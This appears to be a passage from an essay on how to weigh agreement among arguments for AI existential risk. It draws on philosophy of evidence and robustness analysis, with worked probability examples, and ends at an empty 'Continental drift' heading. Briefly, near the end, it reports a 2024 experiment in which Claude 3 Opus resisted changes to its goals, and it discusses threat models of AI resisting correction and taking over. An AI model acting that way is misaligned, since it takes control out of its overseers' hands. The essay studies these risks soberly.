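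Yudkowsky calls a related mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. Once Trump had passed four of them, the same figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky thinks people who reason this way often forget to assume, when they estimate each stage, that the earlier ones have already happened. In his view, they also overlook other ways of reaching the outcome and give every stage a middling probability, so any outcome looks unlikely if it is split into enough stages.

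The last of these errors can inflate a risk as easily as shrink it, because giving a middling probability to every route can make anything look likely. Multiplying stages is not always a mistake, however. The programmer Jeff Kaufman, whose estimates Yudkowsky had also criticised, replied that his probabilities already assumed the earlier stages had gone well. He wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. Another participant in the discussion quoted a report that the best forecasters in a large forecasting tournament used the method all the time.

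Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, suggests listing both routes to catastrophe and ways to survive. An argument for one route gives only a lower bound on the risk, because there may be other routes. To combine several routes, he would add up the probability of each one happening without any of the earlier ones. For five independent routes of 5% each, the sum is 5% + 4.75% + 4.51% + 4.29% + 4.07%, which is again 22.6%. A list of ways to survive gives an upper bound, because humanity might survive in a way that nobody has listed. Dung's example is a world with many powerful AI systems, some misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. He doubts that adding a category for "everything else" would help, since nobody can estimate the probability of stories they have not thought of.

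Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, and are happy to add Dung's example as a fifth story. But they doubt that it overestimates the risk by much. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. He could have some other reason, but a short list covers most cases. This comparison favors their method, because people have seen friends miss many parties but have never seen humanity survive extremely powerful AI.

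Their upper bound also doesn't cover every threat model. They acknowledge that a race to build AI could lead the United States and China into nuclear war before anyone builds a very powerful system. The catastrophe would then happen even though the technical plateau held. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* argues for a partly disjunctive model on similar grounds, because it covers kinds of catastrophe that a model of lost control leaves out.

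Dung's bounds depend on the accuracy of the listener's estimates. If splitting has inflated her figures for each route, her lower bound may be higher than the true risk. But comparing the bounds can expose such errors. Suppose she accepts five independent routes of 5% each and also gives each of the four layers a 50% chance of working if the earlier ones fail. Her lower bound is then 22.6% and her upper bound is 6.25%. If both concern the same catastrophe over the same period, they can't both be right, so she has to lower her estimates for some of the routes or put less trust in some of the layers.

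## What independence requires before two lines of support add up

Ana's and Ben's reports raised the listener's probability from 10% to 31% only because the worked example assumed that the reports were conditionally independent. Real reports may not be. Ana and Ben have different threat models, which makes their reports independent in one sense, but that doesn't guarantee conditional independence, which the listener needs in order to multiply their likelihood ratios.

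### Two meanings of independence

Stegenga and Menon call two pieces of evidence ontically independent if they rest on different materials, assumptions or theories. Hacking's different kinds of microscope meet this condition, and we can establish that by studying the instruments, without knowing their intended use. Conditional independence, by contrast, is always relative to a particular hypothesis.

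A short derivation shows why multiplication needs conditional independence. Call the hypothesis H and the two reports E₁ and E₂. The chance of getting both reports if H is true is the chance of getting the first, times the chance of getting the second once the first has arrived:

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | E₁ and H)

The same rule holds if H is false. Dividing one equation by the other gives the likelihood ratio of the two reports together:

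ratio for both = ratio for E₁ × P(E₂ | E₁ and H) / P(E₂ | E₁ and not-H)

This is true of any two reports. The last fraction measures how much the second report should move someone who has already heard the first. If the reports are conditionally independent, E₁ drops out of the fraction, leaving the second report's own likelihood ratio, P(E₂ | H) / P(E₂ | not-H), so the two ratios multiply. Without conditional independence, the fraction could have almost any value. It is 1 if Ben merely repeats Ana. It can also fall below 1, in which case the second report counts against the hypothesis even if it would support the hypothesis by itself.

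Stegenga and Menon illustrate this last possibility with a murder. Suppose a detective has 100 suspects, half of them from La Jolla, and finds the killer's blond hair and type A blood. Of the 50 suspects from La Jolla, 30 are blond and 30 have type A blood. Of the other 50, 20 are blond and 20 have type A blood. Each clue alone raises the chance that the killer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the two ratios would give 2.25, or a 69% chance. But only 10 of the suspects from La Jolla have both features, compared with 20 of the others, so the chance given both clues is 10 in 30, or 33%.

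The problem is that the two features are correlated among the suspects. The detective could not have found this by inspecting the laboratory, because the hair and blood tests have nothing in common. Similarly, Ana and Ben could draw on entirely different literatures and still give reports whose evidential strengths the listener should not multiply.

Shared assumptions do harm when they could well be false, like Ana's and Ben's premise that greater ability brings power. Stegenga and Menon doubt that any two scientific methods rest on completely separate theories, but they see no threat in a shared theory that is practically certain, such as the wave theory of light.

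Conditional independence guarantees that two supporting reports together support the hypothesis more than either does alone, but the gain may be small, and people often expect more from agreement. Scientists also seldom know enough about how their pieces of evidence are related to be sure that the evidence is conditionally independent. Partly for such reasons, the philosopher Jonah Schupbach has proposed an account of robustness that doesn't depend on probabilistic independence.

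### The mesosome

Biologists once seemed to have an excellent case of agreement between methods. In 1960 Fitz-James described a folded membrane inside bacteria, named it the mesosome, and suggested that many species had one. He had preserved the cells in several ways and seen mesosomes under both electron and light microscopes. He also reported seeing them in living bacteria with a special stain. Other researchers purified mesosomes from several species and ran chemical tests on them. Some thought the function of mesosomes might be to pull copies of the cell's DNA apart during division, because they appeared to touch the DNA.

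Around 1967, the Dutch microscopist Nanne Nanninga tried freeze-fracturing and began to doubt that mesosomes were real. In this technique, researchers freeze cells instead of preserving them with chemicals, break them open in a vacuum and make a metal replica of the broken surface. Nanninga (2023), in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'*, recalls finding no mesosomes in these cells unless they had first been soaked in osmium tetroxide, a standard preservative. Conference audiences responded with disbelief and sometimes open hostility, but most biologists eventually accepted that the chemical preservation had created the mesosomes.

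Stegenga and Menon trace the false agreement to a sample-preparation technique that Fitz-James's methods shared. The microscopes differed, but the same treatment had altered all the cells viewed through them. If there are no mesosomes and the first microscope shows one anyway, the preparation is probably to blame, so the second microscope will probably show one too. The last fraction in the derivation is then close to 1, and the second image adds almost no evidence. This is pseudo-robustness, and a shared mood would have the same effect on Ana and Ben.

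Philosophers disagree about what the mesosome episode shows. Nicolas Rasmussen thought it discredited robustness as a test of what is real, because about 15 years of images from varied preparations had supported an artefact. Sylvia Culp replied in *Defending Robustness* (1994) that biologists had used robustness to reject the mesosome, or at least could have. Hudson disagreed with both the history and the principle, and thought the biologists had put more trust in the process they judged more reliable. On Hudson's account, the listener should spend less time counting threat models and more time looking for someone whom the suspected mood could not have affected.

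However, *Ultrastructure Analysis by Cryo-Electron Tomography Revealed Mesosomes in the Gram-negative Delftia acidovorans* (Afonso, Botting and colleagues, 2026) reports similar folds in about 35% of the cells examined, which had been frozen rapidly without chemical preservatives. The species is only distantly related to the ones that made mesosomes famous, so the finding does not validate the original images, but it does show that a structure can exist in some cells even though the early evidence for it was bad.

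Genetics offers a clearer example of a true conclusion with pseudo-robust support. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty argued that DNA was the substance that could turn harmless pneumonia bacteria into dangerous ones. They had six kinds of evidence, including the substance's chemical composition, its molecular weight, and the fact that an enzyme which destroys DNA also destroyed its effect. Critics pointed out that all six depended on the same purified sample, which might contain up to 5% protein that the chemical tests would miss, and that this protein might be causing the change. The criticism was fair, even though the substance was in fact DNA. Similarly, someone who shows that a mood led to both Ana's and Ben's warnings has removed some of the support for catastrophe but hasn't given any reason to think it won't happen.

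### Broken instruments and biased ones

Philosophers call the general idea behind robustness the variety-of-evidence thesis. It holds that more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Many thought this was obviously true until Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found exceptions with a mathematical model in 2002. *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (Landes, 2020) describes their model and several later ones.

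Bovens and Hartmann assumed that an unreliable instrument gives results at random. Suppose an instrument has a 10% chance of working perfectly and otherwise gives a positive result one time in ten, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Two positive results from this instrument have a likelihood ratio of about 12, while one positive result from each of two such instruments gives a combined ratio of about 4.5. A random instrument would rarely give two positives in a row, so the repetition is evidence that the instrument works. With two instruments, a positive result from one is evidence that the other works only because it makes the hypothesis more likely.

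Faults in real instruments are often more consistent than this. A bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too heavy today will do the same tomorrow, so weighing yourself twice won't reveal the error. Claveau's *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) therefore treats an unreliable source as one that always errs in the same direction. With this change, two fully independent sources always give more support than one source consulted twice.

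A shared mood is a fault of this second kind. If the listener suspects one, Claveau's assumption fits her case better than that of Bovens and Hartmann. She then can't take continued warnings as a sign that their sources are reliable.

### Four ways in which two warnings can be related

In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier combine this kind of bias with a second way evidence can vary. Each report in their model is about a testable consequence, something more likely to be present if the hypothesis is true, and nobody observes the hypothesis directly. Two reports may be about the same consequence or different ones, and may come from one source or from two sources whose faults are unconnected.

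Applied to AI, the model's hypothesis is that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and each consequence is an early sign of it. Ana looks for signs that AI systems resist correction. Ben looks for signs that governments or companies are preparing to use AI against everybody else. Their threat models differ, but if a single disposition, such as a shared mood, shapes both reports, Ana and Ben count as one source reporting two different signs.

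The model needs four numbers besides the listener's 10% prior:

- The chance of a sign if catastrophe is coming, *p*, is 90%.
- The chance of the same sign if catastrophe is not coming, *q*, is 30%.
- The chance that a source is sound, *r*, is 60%. A sound source gives a warning when the sign is there and not otherwise.
- The chance that an unsound source is gloomy, *α*, is 50%. A gloomy source always warns, and the remaining unsound sources are complacent and never do.

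So a source has a 20% chance of being gloomy (*b* in the formulas below). One warning has a likelihood ratio of (pr + b) / (qr + b) = 0.74/0.38, or about 1.95. It raises the listener's probability from 10% to 17.8%. The table shows her probability after two warnings.

| How the two warnings are related | Formula for the likelihood ratio | Ratio | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sign, same source | (pr + b) / (qr + b) | 1.95 | 17.8% |
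| Same sign, separate sources | (pr² + 2prb + b²) / (qr² + 2qrb + b²) | 2.64 | 22.7% |
| Different signs, same source | (p²r + b) / (q²r + b) | 2.70 | 23.1% |
| Different signs, separate sources | ((pr + b) / (qr + b))² | 3.79 | 29.6% |

When the warnings share both the sign and the source, the second adds nothing, because whatever produced the first was bound to produce the second. When they share neither, they are conditionally independent, and the listener can square the ratio for a single warning. Squaring it when they share only the sign or only the source overstates the risk by about seven percentage points.

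If she suspects the source is gloomy, the third row applies. A sound source gives both warnings only if both signs are there, which has an 81% chance if catastrophe is coming and a 9% chance if it isn't. A gloomy source gives both warnings whether or not the signs are there. The second warning therefore raises the probability of gloom from 48% to 67%. It also raises the probability of catastrophe from 17.8% to 23.1%. Both rise because the second warning mainly rules out cases where the source is sound, the first sign appeared and no catastrophe is coming.

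On these numbers, suspecting a shared mood is no reason to ignore the variety of threat models. The variety adds about 5 points for the listener, and would add about 7 if she knew that Ana and Ben were separate sources with the same chance of being gloomy. Hearing Ana's threat model from two unconnected people would count for almost exactly as much as hearing two threat models from people who may share a mood. That near tie depends on the numbers chosen. The variety-of-evidence thesis does not rank the two cases, because the first has more varied sources and the second has more varied threat models.

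Claveau and Grenier prove that two separate sources always give more support than one shared source, whatever the numbers and whether the signs are the same or different. The gain from looking at different signs is less dependable.

### When a second threat model should lower the listener's estimate

Now suppose each sign is rare, with a 20% chance of appearing if catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. Everything else stays the same, and a sound warning still doubles the odds. The next table counts 10,000 possible futures in which Ana and Ben are a single source and look for different signs.

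| What the listener has heard | Catastrophe, sound source | Catastrophe, gloomy source | No catastrophe, sound source | No catastrophe, gloomy source | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's warning | 120 | 200 | 540 | 1,800 | 12.0% |
| Ana's and Ben's warnings | 24 | 200 | 54 | 1,800 | 10.8% |

Ana's warning has a likelihood ratio of about 1.23, and so would the same warning given twice. Adding Ben's different warning lowers the ratio to about 1.09, which brings the listener's estimate almost back to where it began, although his warning alone would have raised it. A sound source would seldom find two rare signs together, even in a future that ends in catastrophe. The second warning therefore raises the chance that the source is gloomy from 75% to 96%, which makes precise the suspicion that people who see disaster everywhere are revealing their own gloom.

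With a shared source, different signs give more support than the same sign only if

rpq + b(p + q − 1) > 0

The left side can be negative only if *p* and *q* add up to less than 1, which means the sign must be more likely to be absent when there is no danger than to appear when there is. This is true of many good tests, including most of the medical screening tests in a review that Claveau and Grenier cite. With signs as rare as those in the second table, a little suspicion reverses the effect of variety. For a source with a 60% chance of being sound, a chance of gloom just under 2% is enough.

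The reversal can also affect evidence strong enough to matter, as an example from Claveau and Grenier shows. The source has a 75% chance of being reliable, and the consequence appears 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. The first report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%. A second report from the same source, about a different consequence, lowers it to 67%.

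Separate sources reduce the problem but don't always remove it. With the rare signs, the combined ratio is about 1.51 when two unconnected people report different signs. It rises to 1.60 when they report the same sign, because each report helps check whether the other person saw something real. So having an outsider confirm Ana's threat model is sometimes better than adding Ben's.

Claveau and Grenier searched the whole range of possible values. Testing different consequences of a hypothesis gave less support than testing the same consequence in 28% of cases with a shared source, and in 18% with separate sources. Nobody knows how often real evidence has each set of values, so these percentages don't tell us how common such cases are in practice. They conclude that the thesis that more varied evidence gives more support is a rule of thumb that is usually right.

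### Common signs and rare ones in the AI case

Whether variety helps the listener depends on the kind of sign Ana and Ben reported. Specific signs tend to be rare. If AI could cause a catastrophe in five different ways, evidence that a particular one is under way might be missing from most of the futures in which catastrophe is coming. If a source claims to see all five under way, the listener should become less worried about AI and more doubtful of the source.

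Broader signs, such as rapid progress in AI, hasty competition between companies and weak oversight, might be present in nearly every catastrophic future, whatever the mechanism. They may also be present in many safe futures, but that does not cause a reversal, because *p* and *q* are both high and their sum stays above 1. A sound observer could easily notice several of these signs, so a second report is less suspicious. These signs are better evidence that AI is dangerous than that any particular threat model is right.

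The listener can also learn from what a source doesn't warn about. In the model, a gloomy source never gives reassurance, so one reassuring report proves that the source is not gloomy. Suppose the listener hears a warning about one rare sign and reassurance about another from the same source. Only sound sources give such mixed reports, and the likelihood ratio is (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.9), or about 1.78. This raises her probability of catastrophe from 10% to 16.5%, compared with 10.8% after two warnings. Someone who fears misaligned AI but finds no sign of coming misuse can therefore provide stronger evidence of catastrophe than someone who fears both.

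This result depends on the strong assumption that gloom makes people warn about everything. Real moods are probably more selective, and a person can be gloomy about AI systems but cheerful about governments. One reassurance from such a person would weaken the suspicion without settling it. The result also reverses when the signs are common, because the absence of a sign that nearly always precedes catastrophe is itself good news.

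### Partly independent sources

Ana and Ben are probably only partly independent sources. They might have read different books but attended the same conferences. In Claveau's 2013 model, making two sources slightly more independent can, surprisingly, make their agreement less valuable, although making them fully independent always makes it more valuable. The loss in value occurred only if the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable. When Claveau and Grenier also let the sources test different consequences of a hypothesis, it could occur however reliable the sources were.

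Landes replied that the fault lay in how Claveau measured degrees of independence. The measure raises certain probabilities to a power that grows as the sources become more independent, then adjusts the others so that the probabilities still add up correctly. For some values, the adjusted probabilities are impossible. If each source has a 2.5% chance of being reliable and an unreliable one has a 90% chance of leaning towards yes, then at one level of partial independence, the chance that one source is reliable while the other leans towards yes is about −0.03%. Landes notes that the same inconsistency also appears in Claveau and Grenier's paper.

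Landes instead proposes a simple mixture, in which half-independent sources behave as if they were equally likely to be one source or two. In the example with common signs, this puts the listener at 25.6%, between the 23.1% for a shared source and the 29.6% for separate ones. Landes proves that with this mixture, every step towards independence increases the support in Claveau's original model. The mixture also suits a listener who is unsure whether a mood exists, since she can set the proportions by how strongly she suspects one.

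This repairs only part of the thesis, as Landes acknowledges. The reversal with rare signs still stands, because it compares fully shared sources with other fully shared sources and so doesn't involve degrees of independence. Landes also hasn't tested every possible measure, or cases with more than two reports. In *On the value of varied evidence for imprecise probabilities*, Landes and Destercke (2025) have since found cases where the thesis fails for people who give a range of probabilities instead of a single figure, such as a listener who puts the chance of catastrophe "somewhere between 5% and 20%".

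### Threat models are causes

All these models treat evidence as an effect of the hypothesis, as a fever is an effect of an infection. A threat model instead describes a possible cause of catastrophe. The listener could apply these models to AI only by replacing each threat model with an early sign, which hides a difference in how the evidence combines.

Stegenga and Menon describe a doctor who hears from a nurse that a patient is receiving one drug and reads on a machine that the patient is receiving another. Each drug helps people with the patient's illness, so either report alone would be good news. But the drugs are lethal in combination, so the two reports together are terrible news. The nurse and the machine are completely separate sources, but the danger comes from how the drugs interact, which the doctor could not discover by checking the sources.

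Likelihood ratios from reports about different causes can fail to multiply even if the causes do not interact. Suppose two independent routes to catastrophe each have a 10% chance of succeeding, for a total risk of 19%. A trustworthy report about one route raises its estimated chance to 20%, and the total becomes 28%. An equally trustworthy, separate report does the same for the other route, and the total becomes 36%. Multiplying the two reports' likelihood ratios for catastrophe would have given 39%. The second report adds slightly less than that because, in some futures, the route it covers leads to a catastrophe that the first route would have caused anyway.

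A shared mood can weaken the evidence much more here. Keep the same two routes, but suppose that one source reports on both, with the same chances as before of being sound or gloomy. A sound source warns about a route only when that route will lead to catastrophe. One warning then raises the total risk from 19% to 38%, but a second warning, about the other route, lowers it to 21%. Both routes lead to catastrophe in only 1% of futures, so a sound source would hardly ever warn about both. Claveau and Grenier report that the variety-of-evidence thesis did no better in structures where the hypothesis has causes, though they leave out the details.

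The size of that fall depends on treating a warning as a claim that catastrophe will happen by a particular route. Researchers more often mean that a route is dangerous enough to deserve attention. A sound observer might say this about several routes, just as a good doctor might warn a smoker about both heart disease and cancer. The listener has to find out which of these claims Ana and Ben are making before she decides how much weight to give a second threat model.

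## Whether agreement among arguments counts like agreement among measurements

Each of Perrin's methods for calculating Avogadro's number started from something molecules had done, such as jostling a grain of resin in water. An AI catastrophe hasn't happened, so it can't affect Ana's or Ben's reasoning in this way. They predict it from assumptions about AI systems and people. Their agreement is therefore more like two computer models giving the same forecast than two instruments giving the same reading.

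Scientists often draw confidence from agreement among models. Lloyd (2014), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, cites a survey of six leading climate journals that found 118 articles since 1990 in which they did so. Philosophers have long disputed whether such agreement is evidence at all.

### Levins and the intersection of independent lies

The dispute began in population biology, where every usable model leaves out most of nature. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) asked how to tell whether a result comes from the important part of a model or from its simplifications. He proposed building several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways, so that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." If the models all lead to a similar result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

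Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, illustrates the method with a model of predators and prey that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed separately in the 1920s. In this model, the two populations rise and fall in endless cycles around these averages:

average predators = r / a

average prey = m / (a × b)

Here *r* is how fast the prey multiply when nothing eats them, *m* is how fast the predators die, *a* is how readily predators catch prey, and *b* is how efficiently they turn prey into young. A pesticide that kills both species lowers *r* and raises *m*, so it leaves fewer predators but more prey. Biologists call this result the Volterra principle. For example, if *r* and *m* are both 0.5 and the averages are 50 predators and 500 prey, a pesticide that changes *r* to 0.4 and *m* to 0.6 changes the averages to 40 predators and 600 prey.

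The model falsely assumes that the prey never run short of food. When modellers corrected this, the endless cycles disappeared, because they had come from that simplification. The Volterra principle still held, and it also held when modellers limited how much each predator could eat, so it apparently did not come from either simplification.

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Orzack and Sober (1993) objected that a biologist who shows that several models imply the same result has examined equations but no data. If she knows that at least one of the models is true, the shared result must be true. But if she knows they are all false, or doesn't know whether any is true, Orzack and Sober thought that their agreement gives her no evidence for the result. Since nearly all models simplify, the method would fail in the cases where biologists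 need it.

Levins replied that biologists do use observation, both to choose the shared assumption and to test what follows from it. Lloyd thinks the two sides misunderstood each other, because Orzack and Sober wanted evidence that a model's prediction was true, while Levins was describing evidence for the model's structure.

Weisberg defends only part of Levins's claim. He argues that comparing models doesn't confirm anything by itself, but helps to identify what he calls a robust theorem, a statement that one thing will lead to another if nothing interferes. For example, if prey growth mostly controls the number of predators, and predator deaths mostly control the number of prey, then a general pesticide will favour the prey. Biologists can believe this because the same kind of mathematics has already described real populations well. To predict what will happen in a particular lake, they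 must still show that both conditions hold there and that nothing else will interfere.

A defender of the robust view could offer a similar theorem about AI: if people build systems far more capable than themselves and cannot control how those systems act or who directs them, then, other things being equal, humanity will lose control of its future. Agreement among threat models may help to support that statement, but the agreement doesn't show that anyone will build such systems, that people will fail to control them, or that nothing else will prevent the outcome. The statement also lacks the record of success that the biologists' equations have. Ben can at least cite rulers who used superior weapons to dominate their neighbours, but Ana has no earlier case of machines taking power.

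### When climate models agree

Climate scientists have far better models than anyone has of an AI catastrophe. Even so, in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker found that none of the arguments she considered justified any of three conclusions about agreement among current models: that it shows an interesting hypothesis about future climate is probably true, that it should greatly increase scientists' confidence in the hypothesis, or that it makes their evidence for it more secure. She called these findings "disappointing". By an interesting hypothesis she meant one that scientists don't already think very likely to be true or false, so her findings cast no doubt on whether greenhouse gases warm the planet.

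Dethier's *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* summarises reasons to discount agreement among climate models. The models leave out some processes and simplify others, often in the same way, and when one model is inaccurate, others tend to be too. Dethier accepts these faults but thinks that agreement can still be strong evidence. Suppose ten models agree on a hypothesis, and each is 1.5 times as likely to give this result if the hypothesis is true. If the results were conditionally independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Dethier then supposes that some shared error explains the agreement five times as well as the truth does. The ratio falls to about 12, which still raises a probability of 50% to 92%.

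Dethier calls these assumptions pessimistic, but much more pessimistic ones are possible. If the ten models were copies of a single program, their agreement would count as only one result, with a ratio of 1.5. We would then have to divide 58 by 38, instead of by the five that allows for some overlap. A listener who starts at 10% would reach 56% with Dethier's ten models but 14% with ten copies. Ten threat models that share most of their doubtful premises could be closer to the ten copies than to Dethier's models.

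There is also less reason to trust each threat model than each climate model. Dethier argues that climate scientists would have noticed if a model were worse than a coin flip, because they compare the models with measurements of the real climate. Climate models also tend to give different answers when they are wrong, so a shared wrong answer is less common. Nobody can test Ana's argument in this way, because we have no record of past civilisations that built advanced AI.

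Even when good models agree, their agreement may not help scientists choose between overlapping ranges. Suppose every model estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. Their agreement supports this range over values outside it. But the models also agree that the warming would be between 1 and 5 °C, so agreement alone can't favour one range over the other. Dethier thinks this is the main reason agreement is of little help in the newest climate research, where scientists usually have to compare such ranges.

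Anyone who thinks catastrophe is likely also accepts that its chance is non-negligible, so these two claims overlap in the same way. The listener might conclude from people's agreement that the risk is not negligible, but she can't learn from it whether the risk is 2% or 60%. For that she has to look at their estimates and the arguments behind them.

### Brownian motion and rival explanations

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, suggests a different way to judge whether a new method adds anything. He thinks it does when it can rule out a rival explanation of the results so far. To do that, it must be likely to match those results if the favoured explanation is true and to differ from them if the rival is true.

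His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving about in water. He ruled out currents and evaporation, then wondered whether the unusual shape of this plant's pollen caused the motion, but pollen from other plants moved too. Powdered minerals also moved, including a fragment of the Sphinx, which counted against a sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in living matter. Later physicists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the particles kept moving. In 1905 Einstein explained that molecules in the liquid were striking the particles. Perrin argued from the long series of experiments that the motion had to come from inside the liquid.

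A calculation with made-up numbers shows why the powdered stone mattered. Suppose someone who has seen only pollen move gives a vital force a 60% chance of being the cause, hidden currents 20% and molecules 20%. Stone has no vital force, so seeing stone dust move as well rules out that explanation and raises the other two to 50% each. Seeing a second kind of pollen move would not have changed the probabilities, because all three explanations predict that it would.

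Brown's experiments were far from independent. He used the same microscope and liquid for pollen and for stone, so one fault could have spoiled both results. On Schupbach's account, this lack of independence matters only if the fault is a plausible explanation that nobody has ruled out. The listener can therefore ask which explanation of the first argument's conclusion would have led her to expect the second argument to fail. This is a more practical question than whether the two threat models are independent.

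Schupbach thinks models work the same way. Suppose someone suspects that the Volterra principle appears only because the original model gives the prey nowhere to hide. A model in which the prey can take cover tests this suspicion, even if it is otherwise identical to the original.

### Harris's two rooms

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account of Brownian motion but argues that the same reasoning fails for many models. Molecules can explain why a real particle moves, but a vaccine's effectiveness can't by itself explain why a computer program predicts that the vaccine will work. We must also assume that the program can reach the right answer other than by luck, just as your weight explains the number on a scale only if the scale works.

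Agreement between models is hard to use as evidence when the models make incompatible assumptions. Suppose two climate models represent clouds in incompatible ways but give the same result. A scientist who thinks the difference matters must believe that at most one of the models is adequate, so she can't explain their agreement by supposing that both are. If she thinks the difference is irrelevant, she already expects both models to give the same result, and running the second can't rule out a rival explanation. If she is unsure whether the difference matters, she still has one of these two problems but doesn't know which.

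Harris compares the scientist to a detective who questions people in one of two rooms. In Room A, at most one person saw the murder. In Room B, either everyone saw it or nobody did, and they have all agreed to give the same answer, so a second answer adds no evidence. Agreement in Room A can still be evidence, even though the people there can't all be witnesses. The more of them name the same suspect, the more likely it is that one of those people is the real witness.

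Suppose there are ten people in Room A and five suspects, each equally likely to be guilty. The table shows how the probability that the first suspect is guilty changes with the number of people who have named him, when nobody has named anyone else.

| People who have named him | One person is certainly a witness, and the others guess at random | There is a 50% chance of a witness, and the others guess at random | There is a 50% chance of a witness, and the others all blame him anyway |
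|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 28% | 24% | 21% |
| 5 | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| 10 | 100% | 60% | 33% |

Unanimity proves guilt only if the detective knows that someone in the room is a witness. This corresponds to Orzack and Sober's case in which at least one model is certainly true. But they underrated agreement when nobody knows whether any of the models is true. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the room contains a witness. If everyone else guesses at random, unanimity raises the probability of guilt from 20% to 60%. If everyone else blames the first suspect regardless, as people with a shared mood would, unanimity raises it only to 33%.

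Ana and Ben make incompatible assumptions about whether AI will obey its operators, so Schupbach's account doesn't fit their agreement. The reasoning about Room A might fit, but Harris warns that it requires some idea of what an adequate model would look like and whether the existing models cover the possibilities. The AI safety researchers surveyed in 2020 gave a median probability of 20% to catastrophes outside the five listed scenarios, so by their own estimates the right threat model may not be among those held in Room A.

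### Two defences of agreement among models

Dethier argues in *The Unity of Robustness* that the same rules of probability apply to models and experiments. We can measure a falling object's speed after one second with a radar gun, or calculate it from a model of gravity. Either result can be evidence, and either can mislead us if the instrument or model is faulty. To combine two results, whether they come from models, experiments or both, we need to know how probable each one is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, and how the results are related.

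Dethier doesn't think incompatible assumptions stop agreement from counting as evidence either. Newtonian and Einsteinian physics rest on contradictory assumptions but give almost identical answers to many questions. The accuracy of the answers is what matters, and a model with false assumptions can give an accurate answer.

However, Dethier concedes that agreement among models is usually weaker evidence in practice than agreement among measurements. Scientists who understand something well can measure it in many ways, but they struggle to build a new model that fits everything they know. When they understand it poorly, they can easily build many models, each of which deserves little trust. This is a reason to be wary of agreement about AI catastrophe, since the large number of threat models may partly reflect how little anyone knows.

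Lehtinen argues in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that repeating an experiment can reveal a fault, but deriving a model's result again from the same assumptions adds nothing. Lehtinen thinks a modeller who replaces one assumption and still derives the result should become more confident that the assumptions she kept are important, and less confident that she needed the one she dropped. She learns most if she had strongly suspected that the dropped assumption was essential.

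McLoone, Orzack and Sober objected in 2025 that what a model implies is a matter of logic, so a perfect reasoner would already know it and learn nothing from another derivation. Lehtinen replies that real modellers often don't know what their assumptions imply until they work it out. Lehtinen also criticises Schupbach's proof for requiring a modeller to be almost certain beforehand that the next model will agree if the favoured explanation is true. A modeller could be that certain only if the change in assumptions already seemed trivial.

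So far the modeller has learned only about her models. Lehtinen thinks observations of the world can also support the results, but only indirectly. Only climate models that include rising greenhouse gases reproduce the warming of the past century. If the same part of the models also produces their forecasts, past temperatures support the forecasts too. Lehtinen adds that this support may never be very strong.

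Ana can argue this way to some extent. Her premise that almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself implies both a future takeover and smaller acts of resistance now, and in the 2024 experiment Claude 3 Opus did resist changes to its goals. But the experiment supports her prediction of a takeover only if the model resisted for the reason her premise gives. If it was instead imitating stories about rebellious machines, a much more capable system might behave differently.

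### Dropping the assumption of a sudden jump

The assumption that AI's abilities will jump suddenly is a good test of these ideas, because Christiano and Grace later argued that misaligned AI would be dangerous even without a jump. If that argument is sound, the danger does not depend on the assumption of a jump, unlike the endless cycles, which depended on the assumption that the prey had unlimited food.

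The more strongly the listener had suspected that catastrophe required a jump, the more her estimate should rise when she becomes convinced of the gradual argument. Suppose she gives a jump a 20% chance and thinks it would bring a 50% chance of catastrophe. Without a jump, she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the gradual argument is sound and zero if it isn't. If she gives the gradual argument only a 30% chance of being sound, her overall estimate is 14.8%, and becoming convinced of the argument raises it to 26%. If she had already given the argument a 90% chance, her estimate rises only from 24.4% to 26%.

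The worry could still come from other assumptions that both versions share: that AI will become very capable, that greater ability brings power, and that people won't correct the problem in time. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* distinguishes a small gain in confidence from high confidence, which requires showing that the result doesn't depend on any of the false assumptions. Removing the jump gives the listener at most the small gain.

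Unlike the original, the gradual argument also needs to explain why people would keep giving AI more control as it spreads through the economy over decades and the harm becomes visible. Competition may be the explanation, but that is another premise that could be false. The conclusion also became weaker, since Christiano and Grace left open whether the harm would be existential. In climate modelling, if replacing one cloud scheme with another halved the predicted warming, that would not count as getting the same result.

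We would also expect the conclusion to survive without the jump if the researchers merely shared a mood, so its survival doesn't rule that out. A better test would follow the method of climate scientists, who removed greenhouse gases from their models to see whether the warming disappeared. The listener can remove the supposed cause of the danger by asking the same researchers, for example, how worried they would be if AI never became better than people at planning or science. If they would be almost as worried as before, their worry did not come from the prospect of very capable AI.

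### Continental drift

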